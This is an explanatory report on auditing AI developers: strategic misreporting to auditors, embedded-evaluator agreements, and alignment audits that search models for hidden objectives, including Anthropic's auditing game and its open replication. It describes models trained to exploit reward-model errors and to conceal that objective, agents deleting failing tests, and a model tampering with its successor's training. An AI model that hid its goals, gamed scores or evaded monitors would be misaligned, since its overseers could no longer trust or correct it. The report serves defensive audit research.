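Publishing detailed results can distort a developer's priorities even if the auditor never releases a test item. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers an auditor that publishes statistics on several categories of harm. To protect the people in the audit data, the auditor uses *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise that no single person's record changes the published figures much. Total accuracy is limited, so a more precise figure for one category means a noisier one for another. The auditor also has limited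 capacity to follow up on the results.

The developer knows how the auditor has divided both. Each category's visibility score is its share of the follow-up multiplied by how informative its statistic is on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer then allocates its effort to minimise visible harm plus its own costs.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 100 times a month and leaks personal data 100 times a month. Effort m on either problem cuts its monthly incidents to 100 × e^(−m) and uses m²/2 of the developer's total capacity of 1. An effort of 1 on each problem would leave about 37 incidents of each kind, or 74 in total. Now suppose the auditor devotes 75% of its follow-up to medical advice and 25% to leaks, and both statistics have an informativeness of 0.8, so the visibility scores are 0.6 and 0.2. The developer's best choice is then an effort of 1.23 on medical advice and 0.70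 on leaks, which leaves 29 incidents of bad advice and 50 leaks. The total rises to 79, even though the category the auditor watches most closely looks better.

Whether that is bad depends on the harms. If one case of bad medical advice is as serious as three leaks, the uneven audit reduces weighted harm from 147 to about 137. Burnat and Davidson give a similar example in which one of three categories counts triple. Shifting accuracy and follow-up towards that category cut their measure of poorly observed harm by 17%. They also show that auditing each category in proportion to its initial harm isn't always best, because the developer's response matters too.

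In their simulations, an audit design that anticipated this response reduced poorly observed harm by 20–44% compared with equal treatment when some harms were more serious than others, and by 5–14% when all were equally serious. The simulations assumed how the developer would behave, and nobody has shown that real developers shift their efforts this way. But an auditor that publishes its priorities should expect the developer to adopt them, and choose those priorities with that in mind. The auditor could also keep its follow-up shares private, although readers still need to know how noisy each statistic is, and publishing that would partly reveal the shares.

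### Gaming a known schedule

Repeated audits let a developer choose when to misreport as well as what to misreport. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds, which could represent six years of half-yearly reports. In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the reported figure with the true value and flags any gap too large to be sampling noise. For a reported value around 50%, the auditor flags gaps of more than about 3 percentage points if the report is based on 1,000 cases, and more than about 10 points if it is based on 100.

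The comparison covers five audit designs: a single audit, an audit every third round, audits in four randomly chosen rounds, an audit every third round with a minimum sample of 500, and occasional audits that become continuous after a suspicious gap. In the main comparison, the company knows the audit dates, or at least the basic schedule. The table gives the average round of detection over 30 runs, counting from round 0. A run without detection counts as 12.

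| How the company misreports | Audit every third round | Other designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 5 points every time | 2.0 | 1.3 with random rounds, 4.0 with escalation, 5.0 with a single audit |
| Reports the best of five estimates | 2.7 | 2.3 with random rounds |
| Reports figures that are two rounds old | 6.4 | – |
| Uses less evidence when results are bad, and adds 5 points | Never | 2.0 with a minimum sample, never with the rest |
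| Adds 5 points in unaudited rounds only | Never | Never |

Choosing the audit rounds at random made no difference to the company in the last row, because it knew the dates. When the auditor kept the random dates secret, it caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that exaggerated every time was caught in round 1.3 on average, and one that guessed the audit dates and reported honestly on those dates was caught in round 2.1.

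Requiring a minimum sample caught the company that reduced its evidence, but it would also flag an honest company reporting on a small group. The basic rule also wrongly flagged honest but noisy reports in about 5% of audited rounds, which gives nearly a one in five chance of at least one false accusation over four audits. A stricter threshold kept that risk to 6.5% or less, but it delayed detection of the company that reported its best estimate from round 2.7 to round 4.2.

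The simulation shows how these loopholes work, but not how often companies use them. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to make the loopholes appear, and the company that behaves only in audited rounds escapes detection by definition when it knows the audit dates.

### Public rules, private test items

The EPA's response to Volkswagen suggests a reasonable approach for AI audits. The auditor publishes its rules, including what counts as a failure, how it scores answers and what range of situations it may test, perhaps with a few sample items. It keeps the actual test items secret.

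Holding some items back also lets the auditor detect narrow compliance. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 items, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. If a model later passes 95% of the public items and 80% of the private ones, the 15-point difference is about seven times its standard error of 2 points, so chance is an implausible explanation. Random assignment matters because the private items might otherwise be harder. Like the comparison between laboratory and road, the gap shows that something is wrong but doesn't show intent, because the public items may have reached the training data through an ordinary web crawl.

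Private test items don't stay private for long if the auditor sends them to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the items or training on them, but the auditor will struggle to verify compliance. It is safer to run the test on a copy of the model in an environment the auditor controls, where the developer can't read the inputs. If that is impossible, the auditor should assume that every item it sends is no longer private. A unique marker string in each test file helps the developer filter the file out of its training data, but only if the developer is willing to do so.

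Rotating test items limits the damage from leaks. An auditor that replaces a third of its items each year has an entirely new test after three years, and it can still use the items that carry over to compare one year's results with the next. Replacing items more often protects better but takes more work, because experts need a long time to write good test items for dangerous abilities.

The auditor can announce how often it will test but keep the dates secret. This works only if the developer has arranged access in advance, because a request for a special account would reveal the date. The auditor can avoid this problem by testing through ordinary customer accounts, much as the EPA did by using rental cars. Such tests also reach the version of the model that the public uses.

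### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't tell whether a secret test is any good. An auditor can report that a model passed after asking it 20 careless questions or 2,000 careful ones, and a lenient auditor has good reason to keep the questions hidden. Secrecy also makes it hard for the developer to contest an unfair result.

Keeping tests secret is a bigger problem in AI than in car emissions. The limit on nitrogen oxides is published, so a secret driving route hides only how the EPA checks it. Dangerous advice and deception have no comparable limit, and the test items often determine in practice what counts as a failure. An auditor that keeps all the items secret may therefore be hiding the standard as well.

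Some of this is fixable. A second body, independent of both the auditor and the developer, can review the test items under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, before using the test. When the auditor later retires and releases the items, anyone can confirm that they are the ones it used. The same method works for a secret list of inspection dates. The weakness is the delay, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the items are released, leaving outsiders unable to rerun the test.

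## Securing access to the model and to the company

An auditor can run its secret test items only on what the developer provides, however good those items are. An auditor with only chat access learns how the model answers in chat, but has to rely on the developer's account of how training went, what staff have seen the model do and how they responded. Deeper access can expose concealment by the model or the developer.

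### What each kind of access makes testable

A coding agent might skip security checks whenever a task doesn't look like a test. An auditor who sees only the agent's outputs can discover this by setting it tasks, but only if at least one is realistic enough not to look like a test.

Access to the weights and activations lets the auditor look inside the model for a cause of its behaviour. For example, if a certain pattern of activations appears whenever the agent handles test-like tasks, the auditor can suppress that pattern and see whether the agent starts skipping checks. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which can help show whether the model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't display it.

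Training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can show when the behaviour began. If the agent still made its security checks at one checkpoint but had stopped by the next, the auditor can examine the training tasks in between to see whether their scoring rewarded speed over care. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective, only the team without the training data failed to find it.

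Internal records can show what the developer knew about a problem and how it responded, which tests of the model cannot reveal. For example, the company's own monitor might have flagged an agent 200 times while staff were using it. The logs would contain the flags, an incident report would give the engineers' explanation, and the minutes of a release meeting might show whether managers knew. The records might also show that someone reported the problem in March and a manager closed the ticket.

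An auditor who talks to staff can learn things nobody wrote down and find out which records to ask for. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*. The conversations need to be private, because few people will criticise a release decision in front of the manager who made it. Employees can be wrong or hold a grudge, so the auditor still needs records to check a serious allegation.

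The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the final version before release is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, for example if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside a developer with access to some or most of what its staff can see), so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. Its point about timing still holds, because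 testing a later version cannot catch an incident that has already happened.

### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues made the general case against relying on black-box access in 2024. Black-box tests can establish that a failure exists, but they reveal little about its cause or about inputs the auditor didn't try. They also examine the product only as a whole. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks certain answers. An auditor who can't switch off the filter can't tell which, so they can't predict what would happen if the filter failed.

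White-box access strengthens the search for failures because an auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. A search that finds no failures is then stronger evidence that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues add that outside-the-box access, such as documentation and the developer's own test results, helps the auditor choose better tests. If the documents show that the developer tested its safeguards only in English, the auditor can start with other languages. They also conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret a result without knowing this.

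The argument for white-box access is hard to dispute in principle, because an auditor who has it can still run every black-box test. How many more faults the extra access reveals in practice depends on the tools and the time available. A team with three months and black-box access may well find more than a team with the weights and four days. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues most strongly for white-box access when auditing for behaviour such as deception, and treats black-box testing as useful for a preliminary assessment. That seems about right, since an auditor checking whether a chatbot gives correct drug doses can do a great deal through the chat window.

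Developers reply that deep access is dangerous. Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model. Companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

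Developers have reasonable ways to reduce the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses there, or admit the auditor to a secure room, and a contract can penalise leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it if even that is too risky. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

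A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 used several of these safeguards. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

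Locked-down devices protect a developer's files, but they don't determine what the auditor may publish. Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In the autumn of 2026, for example, METR analysed about 11 weeks of the company's internal data at Anthropic, interviewed employees, and read public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a finding it could not have reached by questioning Claude.

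Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The details outsiders need to check the estimate might indeed help a competitor, so one option is to let a second reviewer see the unredacted analysis and publish only whether the conclusion follows from it.

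*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the auditor and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. Working on the developer's premises and devices protects the model but exposes the auditor's test items, so an auditor who accepts these conditions should keep some items back for a test elsewhere.

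### Four levels of assurance

An audit report can be worded just as confidently whether the auditor spent a week testing the model through a chat window or a year working inside the company. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, which indicate how much a reader must take on trust to accept the auditor's conclusions.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about the system's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues call this level "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommend it as a general baseline for frontier AI (the most capable models).

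At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks more broadly at risks across the organisation. The auditor might therefore examine how the company uses models it never sells. Brundage and colleagues think that the developers with the most advanced models should aim to reach this level soon.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 involves continuous verification and would allow the auditor to rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and outline research that might make them feasible.

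To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer says that it investigated every serious incident last year. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the investigations that the developer hands over and judge whether they were competent. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare them with the monitoring logs and ask staff about any incidents that are missing. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out both doctored logs and models run on unrecorded hardware, which nobody can currently do for a company with several large data centres.

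A single level can hide differences in an auditor's access to different parts of a company. An auditor might have excellent access to the company's safety tests and none to its security, so the level is informative only alongside a list of what was off limits. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw a finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

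### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It notes that there are no standards yet for what the evaluators should see or how they should report.

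Over the next month the companies and the evaluators argued about terms. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication matters because delaying a report until the developer's next model comes out can be almost as effective as blocking it.

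Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the two sides fixed the categories of redaction beforehand. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

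Agreeing in advance on the categories of information that can be removed is a considerable protection. If the contract allows Anthropic to remove security details, for example, it can't later declare an incident confidential simply because it is embarrassing. The right to object publicly matters most in borderline cases, such as an incident that nobody can explain without describing a weakness in the company's security.

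METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions are understandable and don't imply that Anthropic is using them to hide anything, but each leaves a gap. Without customer data, METR can't check directly how Claude behaves with customers. Without the architecture, it may struggle to judge how a new design affects what monitors can see of a model's reasoning. Legal privilege often complicates investigations of companies, because discussions that go through lawyers can become unavailable to outsiders. An auditor can partly address this by asking for a list of the documents withheld as privileged, with their dates and subjects.

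Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio deserves more caution than one from METR, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review.

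### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing models' internals. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes much of the announcement. The table compares the four arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

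| Arrangement | What it examines | Scale | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with employee-like access | No veto. Narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
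| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI may request redactions. No results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | A group of interpretability researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

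Apollo built its assessment around claims it can try to refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models never attempted it in internal use, and a monitor would detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the claim about training requires far more than the finished model. OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, and results from reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results). These results include the model's reasoning and its rewards. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

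This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable document often contains something confidential too, and Apollo can't judge why OpenAI withheld a document it has never seen.

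The rules on talking to employees are the most unusual part of the agreement. Apollo may speak to people OpenAI has approved and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also needs further support for what it learns from employees before it can publish it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that the account is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

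Attestation has a legitimate use, because people make mistakes in lunch conversations, and an auditor that publishes those mistakes will lose credibility. But it also gives the developer a say over possibly accurate evidence that exists only in someone's memory. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to answer within a fixed time and give a reason for refusing.

Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Meta-transparency doesn't give the public the missing evidence, but it stops readers from mistaking a restricted search for a thorough one. It would have been useful in the summer pilot, where METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions.

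Transluce secured a similar right and used it before starting work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The team will see raw chains of thought from a few models, a selection of OpenAI's internal tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs.

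The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will study at least one. If Apollo is right about the dangers of internal use, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the models where those dangers arise. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions there. It is useful that people outside OpenAI's management will read the unredacted results, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on them.

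### Objections to the embedded programmes

Many safety researchers thought that OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging tool. She suggested that someone who had no Slack and could discuss work only with approved colleagues would hardly count as an employee. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and quotes another critic, Nathan Calvin, who called the details of METR's work "extremely narrow". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its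 scope.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing the company's safety claims.

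A narrow scope is defensible for an alignment audit. In four months, six people may reach a firm answer on whether one training process rewarded subversion, but they would not reach one on whether OpenAI is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends testing specific safety claims for similar reasons, while warning that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. But a narrow scope is a poor way to find out what a developer is hiding, because the developer helped to choose it. OpenAI could pass all four assessments despite a serious failing in a part of the company that nobody examined.

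The lack of Slack access is harder to defend. Formal documents record what a company decided, but engineers tend to use messages to say that a test looks wrong or that they are rushing a release. An auditor could also search those messages for people worth interviewing, without relying on a list from management. OpenAI has good reason to worry about personal conversations and unrelated secrets, but limiting the search to channels about safety, training and incidents would address much of that concern.

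Critics have also called Anthropic's programme too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and predicts that six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents.

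A rough calculation shows where he is right. Suppose a developer produces 1,000 relevant documents a week, and six evaluators each read a different 50, chosen at random. Together they have a 30% chance of reading any particular document. They will probably miss a problem that appears in only one document, but if it appears in five, they have about an 83% chance of reading at least one of them. A small team can therefore detect widespread habits fairly well but will miss many isolated incidents. Good search tools and employees who talk freely improve the odds, which is another reason to press for both.

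### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Access to staff does little to help auditors if staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni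 said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the firings signalled to colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

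OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers after an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders say the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes. They deny that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and say the company has never fired anyone for doing so. They also repeat the company's commitment to outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

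Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons for keeping a personnel matter private, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Either way, an employee who has watched a colleague lose his job after working with METR, without knowing what he did wrong, has good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. thezvi reports that all three see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls asking colleagues, in his last week at OpenAI, why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had publicly promised them employee-like access.

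Written rules on exactly what staff may share with the auditor would help under either account. An honest employee could speak freely, and the company could point to a specific rule when someone breaks it. The contract can also require the developer to tell the auditor, and give it a chance to respond, before removing or disciplining a designated contact.

### Terms to settle before work begins

An auditor has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the developer wants to announce the partnership. It should get the following in writing.

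1. **The claims under examination.** State each one precisely enough that evidence could refute it, and say who can widen the scope if the auditor finds something unexpected.
2. **Model versions.** List the models and checkpoints, including internal-only ones, and agree on how the auditor will confirm that it has the right version.
3. **Depth of access.** Specify whether the auditor can see activations, raw chains of thought and training data, whether it can fine-tune a copy, and whether it can test the model with filters switched off.
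4. **Records.** Name the systems that the auditor can search for itself, including internal messages. For anything excluded, require a list of what was withheld and why.
5. **Staff.** Guarantee private interviews, allow employees to make contact on their own initiative, and give them written protection against retaliation.
6. **Time and people.** Start the clock when the accounts work and the data is available, and extend the deadline by a day for each day the developer loses.
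7. **The auditor's own secrets.** Provide an environment in which the developer can't log test items.
8. **Refused requests.** Set a deadline for answering each request, and let the auditor publish a list of refusals.
9. **Redactions.** Fix the permitted categories and a deadline, and name someone outside the developer's management to settle disputes. The auditor should be free to say when a redaction weakens its conclusions.
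10. **Publication.** Agree on a date after which the auditor can publish without further approval, and decide who receives the full version.
11. **Urgent findings.** Decide whom the auditor can warn immediately, inside and outside the company, if it discovers a serious danger halfway through.
12. **Early termination.** If the developer ends the audit, the auditor should keep the right to say so and to publish what it has already established.

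## Searching a model for hidden objectives

Once access is settled, the auditor can begin an alignment audit, which searches the model itself for hidden objectives. The search goes best when the developer cooperates.

Hidden objectives are difficult to identify because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may have a narrow habit of deleting failing tests, or it may have learned to seek a high score by any means, in which case it will also cheat on tasks that involve no tests. Training the agent to leave tests alone would remove the narrow habit, but if the agent is seeking a high score, the training would only hide that objective.

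Suppose an agent deletes tests that its code fails. Auditors write down competing explanations early, such as that the agent seeks high scores or that it merely dislikes failing tests, and look for evidence that separates them. They change one detail of the task at a time, such as whether anyone will score the result, and search the training data for documents or rewards that could have taught the behaviour. With white-box access, they can also find which internal patterns are active while the agent deletes a test, and suppress them to see whether the deletions stop. Finally, they use each explanation to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. For example, a score-seeking agent should pad an essay when it reads that the graders reward length, but an agent that merely dislikes failing tests should not. If a prediction fails, the auditors return to their list of explanations.

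### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's chocolate-recipe experiment tested this kind of search. A red team prepared the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, behind a strict information barrier. The model learned about the 52 errors of reward models from invented documents and was then trained to exploit them. After this training, it still readily admitted to seeking high scores. The red team trained it to stop admitting this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, so that hiding its objective became another way to score well.

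The four "blue teams" had varying access to the model, and all but one had a representative sample of its training data. They first investigated freely and later learned which odd behaviour they had to explain. The red team graded their answers on whether the teams attributed this behaviour to errors in reward models and listed all 52 errors.

The teams began by chatting with the model and listing its many oddities. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of an answer for it, worded like private notes, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. These were good leads, but none supplied the list of 52 errors.

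Once the three successful teams had found the training documents about reward models, they could read the list of errors there or ask the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models. The model answered that question, though it would not explain its own motives. The fourth team could have asked the same question, but without the documents it would first have had to guess that reward models were involved.

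The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

### Sparse autoencoders and semantic search

The fastest team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for making a model's activations readable. At each word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers train it to reproduce the original numbers using as few patterns as possible. They call the patterns *features* and label each one by reading the texts where it is most active. A feature that is active on soufflés, stews and oven temperatures probably relates to cooking.

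The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the features it activated. One was most active on the training documents about errors in reward models. At first this looked like a way to extract the model's hidden knowledge.

Anthropic later found a simpler explanation. *Semantic search* ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, without looking at the model under investigation. When researchers used it to search the training data with the same sentence, they found the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so semantic search was enough.

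Inspecting a model's features is more useful than semantic search when the auditor doesn't know what to search for. If the query is an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, semantic search returns more recipes. But when Anthropic examined the features active while the model wrote the omelette recipe, it found some about errors in reward models as well as the expected ones about cooking. Turning the reward-model features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. That is much stronger evidence than a suspicious document, because a training set may contain thousands of odd documents that never affected the model's behaviour.

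The training data for Anthropic's autoencoder included the planted documents, an advantage that other auditors may lack. Anthropic says the work doesn't establish whether such tools help in real audits.

### Role-reversed questions and the open replication

A language model can write either side of a conversation because it learned from text by all sorts of people. Training it to hide an objective when it writes as the assistant may not affect what it writes in other roles. Anthropic had a model with a hidden objective write the user's messages too, and the imagined user sometimes asked directly about that objective. In another version, the auditor starts a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour and the model finishes the explanation.

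These methods produced revealing text in 1.2% of samples for the user's role and 11.4% for the third-person description. Such low rates can still be useful because samples are easy to generate, though the auditor has to recognise the revealing ones. At 1.2%, 100 samples have about a 70% chance of including at least one revealing text, and at 11.4%, 20 samples have about a 91% chance.

The methods failed on a second model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and trained it more thoroughly against confessing. Before that last step, the model freely explained its odd habits and even attributed them to the reward models. Afterwards, it almost never confessed, even when asked role-reversed questions that the training had not covered or questioned by an automated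 interrogator that already knew the objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. They added up each feature's activity across many conversations and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One was active whenever the model exploited a reward-model error, whether it was recommending a film, urging the user to vote or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the planted documents.

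It is less clear that an auditor would have understood the feature. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and to some writing about machine learning. The researchers knew what they were looking for and ran no auditing game, so they don't claim that the feature would have led a team to the answer. A team could have learned from it that a dozen apparently unrelated habits share a cause, which is useful to know early on.

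The replication also included a good example of testing an objective by prediction. The model read several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, say, bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. In other runs, the article attributed the preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that seeks reward should use more bullet points only when the preference is attributed to reward models. Training widened the gap between the two cases by 11 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only slightly in Llama, where the margins of error largely overlapped. The Llama model did exploit errors that had been left out of its training, so it had learned something general, but this result makes it doubtful that its objective was quite the same as Claude's.

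Such a test needs a fair number of prompts. With 100 prompts for each version of the article, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 7 points, so a gap of 11 would not be convincing. With 400 for each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and a gap of 11 would be hard to dismiss.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often build a new model by training an old one further. An auditor who has both versions can look only at what changed.

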